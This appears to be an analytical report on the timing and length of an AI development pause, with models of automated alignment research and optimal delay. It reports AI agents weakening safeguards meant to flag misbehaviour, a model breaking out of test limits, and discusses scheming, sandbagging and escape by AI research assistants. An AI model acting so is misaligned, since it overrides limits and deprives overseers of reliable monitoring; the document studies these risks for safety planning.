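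### Whether the models of 2026 have narrowed the disagreement

Views about timing also depend on politics. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduced his discussion with Kokotajlo with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If more capable models made the danger clearer, governments might agree to a longer pause later. But a later pause would also cost more, because AI would be worth more to the economy by then. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

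Erdil also has less reason to hurry. He sees a 10–20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself on a fixed supply of chips within the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. A pause in December 2026 would already be close to dangerous capability on Kokotajlo's and Christiano's views, but probably still early on Erdil's. Much of their disagreement about when to pause is therefore about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, rather than how hard it will be to align.

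One of the best arguments against pausing in 2023 was that researchers had nothing suitable to study. The models of 2026 have weakened that argument. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 but now wants to start immediately, and some supporters of a pause accept that 2023 may have been too early. People on both sides can therefore agree that it is worth slowing down now to study existing models.

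The two sides still disagree about whether researchers also need the next models. Waiting makes most sense for someone who expects only a short pause, thinks researchers will learn far more from stronger models, and trusts developers to recognise the danger and protect their models from theft. An early pause is more attractive to someone who doubts that developers can do either, or who thinks a pause could last as long as the work requires. The 2026 models give each side some support. They show faults that researchers could not study in 2023, but they are also better at recognising the tests developers would use to decide when to stop.

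## How much of the alignment work can AI systems do?

The case for slowing down later rather than now depends heavily on how much AI will be able to help with alignment by then. Once AI systems can do research as well as the best people, a company can run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person and around the clock. The copies could do years of alignment work in months, so a short slowdown at that point might achieve as much as a far longer one earlier. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down at about this stage, as AI gets closer to being able to improve itself.

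Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for relying on such help in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The goal is to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that Carlsmith uses for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align a weaker system. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. People who could solve the whole problem alone could therefore also solve it with an MVP's help, and people who would fail alone might succeed with that help.

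This is a good reason to ask how hard it is to build a trustworthy AI researcher, rather than how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence without AI help. But a company might still mistake an untrustworthy system for an MVP, or build a trustworthy one too late to use it.

### How much research fits into six months

Suppose AI systems make most alignment research thirty times faster. Six months would then seem to hold fifteen years of work. The true figure would be lower, because some of the research would go no faster than before. Let b be the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, measured by how much of the total time it takes today, and let s be how many times faster the rest becomes. The total speedup is then

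1 / (b + (1 − b)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. If s is 30 and b is 20%, research goes 4.4 times faster, and six months yields about 2.2 years of work. If b is 1% instead, research goes 23 times faster, and six months yields about 11.6 years of work. The table gives the years of work that fit into six months for other values of s and b.

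| Share that AI cannot speed up | Rest goes 3 times faster | Rest goes 30 times faster | Rest goes 300 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 11.6 | 37.6 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Faster models help a great deal when b is tiny, but the benefit shrinks to almost nothing as b grows. With b at 20%, raising s from 30 to 300 adds only about three months of work. A company in that position would gain little from using a more capable and more dangerous model, and should try to remove the bottleneck instead.

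The value of b also affects which kind of slowdown seems long enough. If s is 30 and b is 1%, the thirty years of work that Yudkowsky thought alignment could easily need would take a little over fifteen months, which would fit into a brief buffer. If b is 20%, the same work would take almost seven years and would need something closer to the adaptive slowdown in *AI 2040*.

### What could hold the work up

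Nobody has measured b for alignment research, but long training runs are probably part of it. To learn whether a new training method makes a frontier model honest, researchers have to train a frontier model that way, which may take months however quickly AI systems design the run and analyse the results. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability research does, so many of them avoid this problem. But if the first and longest stage of training turned out to give models dangerous aims, researchers might have to repeat that stage in many versions, and b would rise.

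The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the amount of work, but people may need to check an AI system's results more carefully than a trusted colleague's. If the extra checking takes a tenth of the time that the whole project would have taken without AI, six months would yield 3.5 years of work instead of 11.6, even with b at 1%.

Conceptual dead ends are harder to quantify. A research field can spend years on a mistaken idea, and copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake. If only a slow experiment or an unusually independent critic could show that the idea is wrong, running more copies would just produce more work on it.

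Such delays take up most of the time once everything else is fast. With b at 20% and s at 30, the fifth of the work that AI cannot speed up accounts for 88% of the time the project still takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on AI use by the company's own researchers, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will likewise take a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

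Companies also have to make AI systems good at alignment research. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith has no clever solution and thinks companies will have to put in the money, staff and time.

### Research that people can check

Fast research is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is right. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text, has improved. In normal science, they have to judge experiments and explanations, but new data or a mathematical proof can show them where they went wrong. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

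Capability research benefits a lot from clear measurements. Some alignment work can also be measured, such as making a model lie less often in a test. Other alignment work is experimental science, such as finding out why the model lies, and some is largely conceptual, such as deciding whether a safety argument covers every way a superintelligence could go wrong. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work and less sure about the conceptual work, because people have a much better record of settling scientific questions than philosophical ones.

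Carlsmith's main answer to this difficulty is to automate the experiments first and use them to improve the checking. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to find the answers with the model's help. The physicists might use debate, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If they reliably reached the right results, people would have some reason to trust the method on questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers could also insert mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

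Another test is to train a model on easy problems and see how it does on harder ones that people can still check. This gives some evidence of how the model will behave on problems that are too hard to check. All of these tests rely on the model behaving much the same when nobody can catch its mistakes, which is a large assumption about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

Carlsmith also expects companies to work on checking AI systems' work for commercial reasons, because a model that flatters its users or cheats is less useful in every field. But while a company can rerun a capability experiment that a cheating model has spoiled, it may not get a second chance if the model spoils the evidence that a superintelligence is safe.

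A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the online forum LessWrong thought capability research might always be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort people put into automating alignment. The reader's reason was that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by things like revenue, but have to judge alignment themselves and may judge it wrongly.

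*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest AI systems could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, because many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success. Even a low error rate can undermine an assessment. If it depends on twenty results from AI systems, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, there is about a one in three chance that at least one result is wrong. A second AI system could check the first, but both might miss the same errors.

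### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI systems doing alignment research. Agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten known faults in another model, one at a time, while preserving most of that model's general ability. The faults included deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and used the model's scores on public safety tests to improve the method.

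The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same tests for up to eight hours each, and their methods did worse than the best AI methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

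This is strong evidence that AI can already do some useful alignment research, but much weaker evidence about what it could do during a slowdown close to superintelligence, because the experiment kept b small. The training runs were short, and a test score decided whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they are easy to measure, unlike harder problems such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study, acknowledges that success in alignment is much harder to measure than common failures. A model could do well on all ten faults and still have another that nobody has written a test for.

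There is more evidence on AI research in general. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

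OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not purely reflect better models. The figures understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

Even an eight-hour task is short compared with a research project that lasts months. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

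The formula shows why figures like these may mean a modest speedup. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go a little less than twice as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because people also work faster with an agent's help, or smaller, because they lose time on its failures.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that avoids the problem of researchers choosing their own tasks. METR asked everyone to make the same training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The experiment did not measure how much faster either group was than people with no AI. A script's running time is also about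 as easy to check as any research result. Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with quick experiments or clear outcomes, so it is better evidence that s is growing than that b is small.

### Helpers with aims of their own

The checking problem becomes worse if the AI systems doing the research are scheming. Bowkis and colleagues use this word for an agent that strategically pursues a hidden objective, which goes further than cheating on a single task. A manager whose code reviews catch honest mistakes may still miss a bug that an employee deliberately hid. A scheming AI could also withhold its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging, so people would have no chance to check them.

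Carlsmith hopes that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't scheme. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and that the first such research systems might resemble those models if they arrived soon. A system may not need long-term goals, or much knowledge of its situation, to be useful on narrow tasks. If the first research systems did tend to scheme, developers might still be able to detect and prevent it, with weaker AI systems helping in the research.

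A more dangerous option is to get good work out of systems that are scheming. People would have to check every result thoroughly, overcome sandbagging and stop the systems from escaping. Carlsmith thinks developers heading for this situation should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they have to use scheming systems, he thinks they should do so only until they know how to build trustworthy ones. Getting good work out of scheming systems would be easier for experiments than for conceptual research, because people can check experiments more thoroughly.

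Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will be strong enough to solve alignment while it is still safe. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do top-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have systems capable of that research for at least some time before a takeover. That is plausible, but AI might become useful for this research only weeks before it becomes dangerous, and developers would then need to slow down to have time to use it.

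In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The incident is a small example of how AI systems working inside a company can damage the monitoring that people would depend on during a slowdown, though it does not show that the agents had a hidden plan.

### Faster capabilities

An AI system that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* notes that many alignment tasks are probably ordinary engineering, such as debugging large programs and finding good training data. The difficulty is making alignment research grow in proportion to other AI research.

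AI help with alignment research can shorten the necessary delay even if AI also speeds up capability research. Suppose alignment needs four more years of work and dangerous AI is two years away. Without AI's help, developers would have to delay dangerous AI by two years. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes 4.8 months and dangerous AI is 2.4 months away, so a delay of 2.4 months is enough. But if capability research goes ten times faster and alignment research only 1.5 times, alignment takes 32 months and the necessary delay grows to almost thirty. When capability research goes ten times faster, AI's help shortens the delay only if it makes alignment research more than about 1.8 times faster.

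Carlsmith is not very worried that efforts to automate alignment research will speed up capabilities. He argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety projects add relatively little, and that safety researchers can focus on using well the AI systems that will exist anyway. This argument is convincing for a small safety team, but less convincing as a defence of a company that builds automated AI researchers partly because they might one day solve alignment.

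During a slowdown, a company could in principle move its AI researchers from capabilities to alignment, but OpenAI's experience shows that this does not happen automatically. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its new Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for one type of training research on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but much of the work moved to other models, where increased use offset about 85% of the fall.

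OpenAI's measure of staff contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The company attributed this partly to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face. A slowdown could produce a similar shift toward safety work if managers or governments insisted on it, but limiting one kind of model probably wouldn't do so by itself.

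### A long pause or a well-run one

If AI systems do most of the research during a pause, the results depend heavily on who directs them. In an online exchange before the break-in at Hugging Face, one participant argued that a pause's management would matter much more than its length. They preferred a one-year pause run by someone like Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, to a three-year pause run by the average AI company leader. They expected safety research to go more than ten times as fast under good management as under bad, whereas making a pause ten times as long would take immense diplomacy.

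This participant imagined managers choosing among three AI models. The first would make research 10 times faster, with a 0.2% annual risk of existential catastrophe. The second would make it 20 times faster with a 1% annual risk, and the third 40 times faster with a 5% annual risk. Good managers would choose the right model, watch it closely and move to a stronger one as their safeguards improved.

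The time available still matters a good deal with these numbers. Twenty years' worth of research would take two years with the slowest model, at a total risk of about 0.4%; one year with the middle one, at about 1%; and six months with the fastest, at about 2.5%. Managers with only six months would therefore have to do less research or accept about six times the risk that managers with two years would face.

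A critic in the exchange expected everyone to die soon after any fixed-length pause ended, even if AI was powerful enough to help with the research. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because it gives people three times as long to live, and better management changes little. The critic was less firm about pauses that last until a model is aligned. Management matters most to people who think the research has a real chance of succeeding.

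Another reply was that AI will probably become dangerous before it can even double the speed of the most important alignment research. The first participant disagreed, because models were getting better at programming and mathematics faster than their behaviour was getting worse. They said they would change their mind if models stopped getting better at judging which research to pursue while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious than earlier misbehaviour, but agents have become much better at research since then, and Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test limits far less often than its predecessor.

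A third participant would rather have one year of research with AI close to superintelligence than a hundred years with the AI of the time. But they feared that some company would use that year to let its AI improve itself, so they wanted as few leading companies as possible when the pause began.

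## How long a slowdown is best when nobody knows how hard alignment is?

However well people manage the research, they still have to decide when to end the slowdown. Each extra year gives them more time to make superintelligence safe but also delays any good it could do. This report's own small model, below, illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence at once. Suppose safety research lowers this chance at a steady rate k, so that after T years of slowdown it is p × exp(−kT), where exp is the exponential function. With k = 1, the risk falls by 63% a year. With k = 0.1 it falls by about 10% a year, and with k = 0.01 by about 1%. Waiting has a cost too, because some people die before the benefits arrive and the world faces other dangers in the meantime. Let the value of a good outcome shrink at a rate of c a year. If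 a safe superintelligence today is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, a slowdown of T years is worth

V(T) = exp(−cT) × (1 − p × exp(−kT)).

The first factor is the share of the benefits that survives the delay, and the second is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The slope of V is

exp(−cT) × [p(k + c) × exp(−kT) − c],

so waiting longer helps for as long as the bracket is positive. It reaches zero at

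T = (1/k) × ln(p(k + c)/c),

which is the best length. If this comes out negative, the best slowdown is none at all. The table gives the best length when waiting costs 1% a year (c = 0.01).

| How fast research lowers the risk | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| k = 0.1 | 1 year | 17 years | 23 years |
| k = 0.01 | None | None | 59 years |

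Three people who all put the initial risk at 50% could therefore want a slowdown of about four years, one of 17 years, or none, because they disagree about how much time helps. The longest optimal delay for that level of risk is about 23 years, when k is roughly 0.03. If research reduces risk faster than that, a shorter delay is enough, and if it works much more slowly, waiting helps too little to be worthwhile. When k is 1, raising the initial risk from 50% to 90% adds only seven months to the optimal delay.

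The formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting, c/(k + c), which is about 1% when k is 1 and 9% when k is 0.1. A higher initial risk means a longer wait but does not change this threshold.

If a decade of delay cuts the risk from 50% to 15%, roughly as Daniel Kokotajlo expects, k is about 0.12 and the best slowdown lasts almost 16 years. These figures are rough because his two estimates describe slightly different outcomes.

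Suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, though Amodei has not given numbers like these. If each year of delay loses 1% of what is at stake, the best slowdown is about five years, which is longer than the extra year or two he asks for. If each year loses 10%, the best slowdown is two years. Someone who thinks the risk falls this quickly would prefer a short slowdown only if they also thought delay does a lot of harm. They might think so because they fear an authoritarian rival will get ahead.

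### The value of a world without superintelligence

The strangest entry in the table is for a 50% risk that research lowers by only 1% a year. The best choice there is to accept the 50% risk of catastrophe immediately. This happens because the model gives no value to the years people spend waiting, or to a world that never builds superintelligence. In the model, waiting therefore helps only by lowering the risk, which it hardly does at 1% a year.

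Most people would say that the present world is worth something. Let w be the value of life without superintelligence, as a share of the value of life with a safe one. The value of a slowdown is then

V(T) = w × (1 − exp(−cT)) + exp(−cT) × (1 − p × exp(−kT)),

and the best length becomes (1/k) × ln(p(k + c)/(c(1 − w))). The next table keeps the initial risk at 50% and the cost of waiting at 1% a year.

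| How fast research lowers the risk | Life without superintelligence is worth nothing | It is worth 60% as much as life with a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| k = 0.1 | 17 years | 26 years |
| k = 0.01 | None | 92 years |
| k = 0 (no progress) | None | Never build it |

When research makes no progress, building superintelligence is worth 0.5 on any date and never building it is worth 0.6, so an indefinite halt is the best choice. More generally, without research progress, a halt is better whenever w is greater than 1 − p. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would prefer a halt if they thought life without superintelligence was worth more than a tenth of life with it, while someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to think it was worth more than nine tenths.

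People who expect little progress on alignment can thus end up at opposite extremes, depending on how good they expect the future to be without superintelligence rather than on their views about AI research. Scott Alexander, who is pessimistic about a world without advanced AI, would choose a lower w than someone who expects that world to keep improving. When k is 1, the choice of w hardly matters, because the two columns differ by less than a year.

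### Changing the plan along the way

So far each person has known k. Suppose instead that k is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, with the initial risk again at 50%, a loss of 1% for each year of waiting, and w back at zero. If people have to choose the length of the slowdown in advance, the best choice is about ten years, which is worth 0.82 on average. That is six years too long if research turns out to work quickly (k = 1) and seven years too short if it works slowly (k = 0.1).

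If they learned k at the start, they would choose 3.9 years in one case and 17 in the other, for an average value of 0.86. The gain of 0.04 is worth about as much to them as reaching a good outcome four and a half years sooner. Learning k at any time before year 3.9 would be early enough, because the two plans are the same until then.

The evidence has to be good, though. Suppose alignment research is progressing slowly, but a misaligned system makes progress look fast in tests. People would then end the slowdown after 3.9 years whether research was fast or slow, and the average value would be 0.79, which is worse than with a fixed ten-year slowdown. If the evidence errs equally often in both directions, following it is better than the fixed plan only if it is wrong less than about 30% of the time. An adaptive slowdown is therefore most attractive to people who expect to measure alignment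 progress reliably. People who expect misleading evidence have a reason to prefer a length chosen in advance, or a halt that ends only with very strong proof.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known in this field for warning about existential risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, and about 170,000 people die every day.

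He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence would cure ageing, leaving everyone with the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old today and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

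These calculations include only people alive today, not the generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes those generations to future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether AI systems have moral status.

His first timing model has the same form as the illustration above, with a yearly loss from waiting of 2.5% (one death per 40 years of life) and a w of about 3% (40 years divided by 1,400). The table gives some of the model's optimal delays.

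| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Many of these delays are short, but some are longer than the surgery comparison suggests. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should wait more than nine years, about as long as the delay in *AI 2040*. They should then go ahead at a risk of about 19%, which many supporters of that plan would find far too high.

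Bostrom also varies the assumptions about what people value. This hardly changes the best delay when safety progress is fast, but changes it a great deal when progress is slow. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay was originally zero. It becomes 29 years if people care 3% less about each successive year of the future. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, and rises to 4.4 years if extra years of life also have diminishing returns. People who think alignment is hardest can therefore learn little from the model about the best delay until they decide how to value a very long life.

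The fuller model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has two phases. The first lasts until someone could deploy superintelligence, and the second is a deliberate pause before full deployment. Like other supporters of a late pause, Bostrom expects safety research to be much more productive once researchers can study the actual system and get its help, then to slow as they run out of easy problems. In a typical scenario, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

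If such a system existed today with a 50% risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, after which people would deploy the system with a risk of about 26%. The best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5% and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the lengths mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom chose. A more reliable lesson is that if progress comes in a burst and then slows, it makes sense to wait for the burst but much less sense to wait long after it.

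Hurrying through the first phase can even make sense, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system arrives. The best plan in the model would be to get the system immediately, if anyone could, and then pause for 1.3 years.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a system is dangerous only once people deploy it. In the model, researchers can study a finished superintelligence for months without any risk that it escapes, deceives them or is stolen. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous around that time, and finds that the best pauses are then shorter. But if the undeployed system is a large part of the danger, there is less reason to hurry to build it.

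Bostrom also replaces the single date with a policy that responds to tests. Developers start by assigning equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at deployment from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Testing makes people better off in all eight scenarios, by up to 3.6%. Bostrom points out that it can help only if the people in charge act on the results.

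None of this supports the pauses that governments might actually impose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause could come too early, seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again. It could exempt the military and so move AI research to places with less oversight. If governments ignored calls for a pause and nothing terrible happened, people might stop listening to those who had warned them. A temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause, since that kind of pause is less likely to become permanent.

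One reader objected that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but the problem remains, because people deciding whether to support a pause have to consider how likely they are to get a bad one.

### What Bostrom's critics say

Much of the criticism is about who and what the model includes. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future people, since Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that their interests matter enormously. Häggström also thinks this omission lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that policymakers may still draw from the paper. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1%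 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but if people value extra centuries much less than Bostrom assumes, they lose less by waiting.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit also objected that even someone who cares only about people alive today should recognize that those people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. The model counts how long and how well people live, but leaves out most of these wishes. Another critic, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

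Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. In response to the wishes Kulveit mentioned, he said people who want more time for their children's sake may also want less time for their parents' sake. Habryka agreed that governments do not give future people equal weight, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

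A reader who rebuilt the first timing model showed how much this dispute affects the length of a delay. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait eleven years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk would be about 6%, compared with 19% after the eight-month delay. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to extend a brief buffer to the length of an adaptive slowdown.

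The same reader compared the 97% limit to a plan that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, but almost everyone would reject the plan. Bostrom answered that the limit was meant to show only when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop.

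The reader also worried that launch might be postponed forever under the model. If waiting three years is best today, and next year's population has the same life expectancy, waiting three years might be best again next year. This does not happen in the first timing model while research keeps lowering the risk, because people launch when the risk reaches a fixed level and each year of progress brings that date closer. Bostrom sees a different way for a delay to go on forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

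Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence, even though he agrees that longer lives could justify far longer delays. In the scenario where a capable system exists today with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old at the start of the pause. Bostrom answered that medical progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, the best delay for existing people would be longer under a plan like *AI 2040*, which allows such AI, than under a halt at today's level.

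### Limiting the risk instead of the time

Economists have started to model slowdowns in which nobody knows how well safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts with a hypothetical government that promises to keep the danger at or below a certain level every month and to delay no advance by more than a year. The government might not be able to keep both promises, because if safety research is slow, a year would be too little time to get the danger under the limit.

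The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not treat them as estimates. In that example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. Without safety research, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to get below it.

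If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 34 months, and no plan can satisfy both promises. The government would then have to accept more danger or more delay, and it has to write the rule before it knows how productive safety research will be.

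Extra spending can't easily replace the missing months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model with the same assumptions about safety research, gives computing power steeply diminishing returns, so a company that quadruples the share devoted to safety learns only one and a half times as fast. Nobody has measured these returns, but if they are close to the model's, even a well-funded safety team needs time.

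The best plan Gan finds for keeping both promises is for the company to stop improving its AI for a year, work only on safety, and then follow its original path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of that power to match its earlier rate of progress and can spend the rest on safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. For two and a half years, the company would have no computing power left for customers.

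Gan also compares start dates for a one-year pause in which safety research gets the computing power that capability research would have used. Pausing at the start of the 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and researchers also lose half of what they learned from weaker systems. In that case, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

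Gan's advice to pause early differs from Bostrom's advice to pause late because their models make different assumptions about what is dangerous. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous every month it exists, and if development continues at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause that starts near the end therefore leaves people with a system that could already escape their control. In Bostrom's model, people can study the system safely until they deploy it. Which advice is better depends largely on whether developers can contain such a system. Gan's pause is still not very early by today's standards, since it begins only once AI has automated software engineering.

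Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at MIT, make a more general argument for adapting in *Technology Speed Limits*. They consider a government that doesn't know what an AI company has learned about its technology, or exactly what the company wants. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it suffers less from the harms or keeps more of the gains. Both sides can learn by developing the technology further, which they cannot undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

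They prove that society gets the best possible worst-case guarantee when the government limits how far the company can go in each period and adjusts that limit as it learns more. No tax or fixed cap can do better. This is because a company that likes to gamble will stay below the limit only if it has received bad news or expects to learn something useful by waiting, and society gains from its caution in both cases.

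Of the rules with this guarantee, an adjustable limit of this kind is also the only one the government would never later want to replace. By contrast, if research clearly worked quickly, people would want to end the illustration's fixed ten-year slowdown after four years, and a promise to continue for six more would be hard to believe.

The proof does not determine how long a slowdown should last, and it assumes that the government can see how far the company has gone and can stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from AI without it causing significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be today, who should set them and how to enforce them.

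## How much time can a slowdown buy before it breaks down?

A year-long slowdown does not necessarily delay dangerous AI by a year. If a company stops training new models but its researchers keep working, they can apply what they have learned when training resumes and make up much of the lost time. The delay is the difference between when dangerous AI arrives and when it would have arrived without the slowdown. Nobody can observe both dates, so people have to estimate the delay with a model.

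### What the measures of late 2026 would buy

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from automating all coding to superintelligence. In the model, better AI speeds up AI research, which brings the next milestone closer. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to estimate the date of the first milestone from how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They measure the gain in speed, which is 0.5 if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI. They then estimate how long this gain takes to double, and extend the trend until a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI.

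One can estimate the delay from a measure by adding it to the model and seeing how much later the milestones arrive. The table gives the results for the waiting periods in Amodei's November essay. The first two columns of delays are Lifland's and the last is from Gould and Bostock, who used the same model.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
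|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

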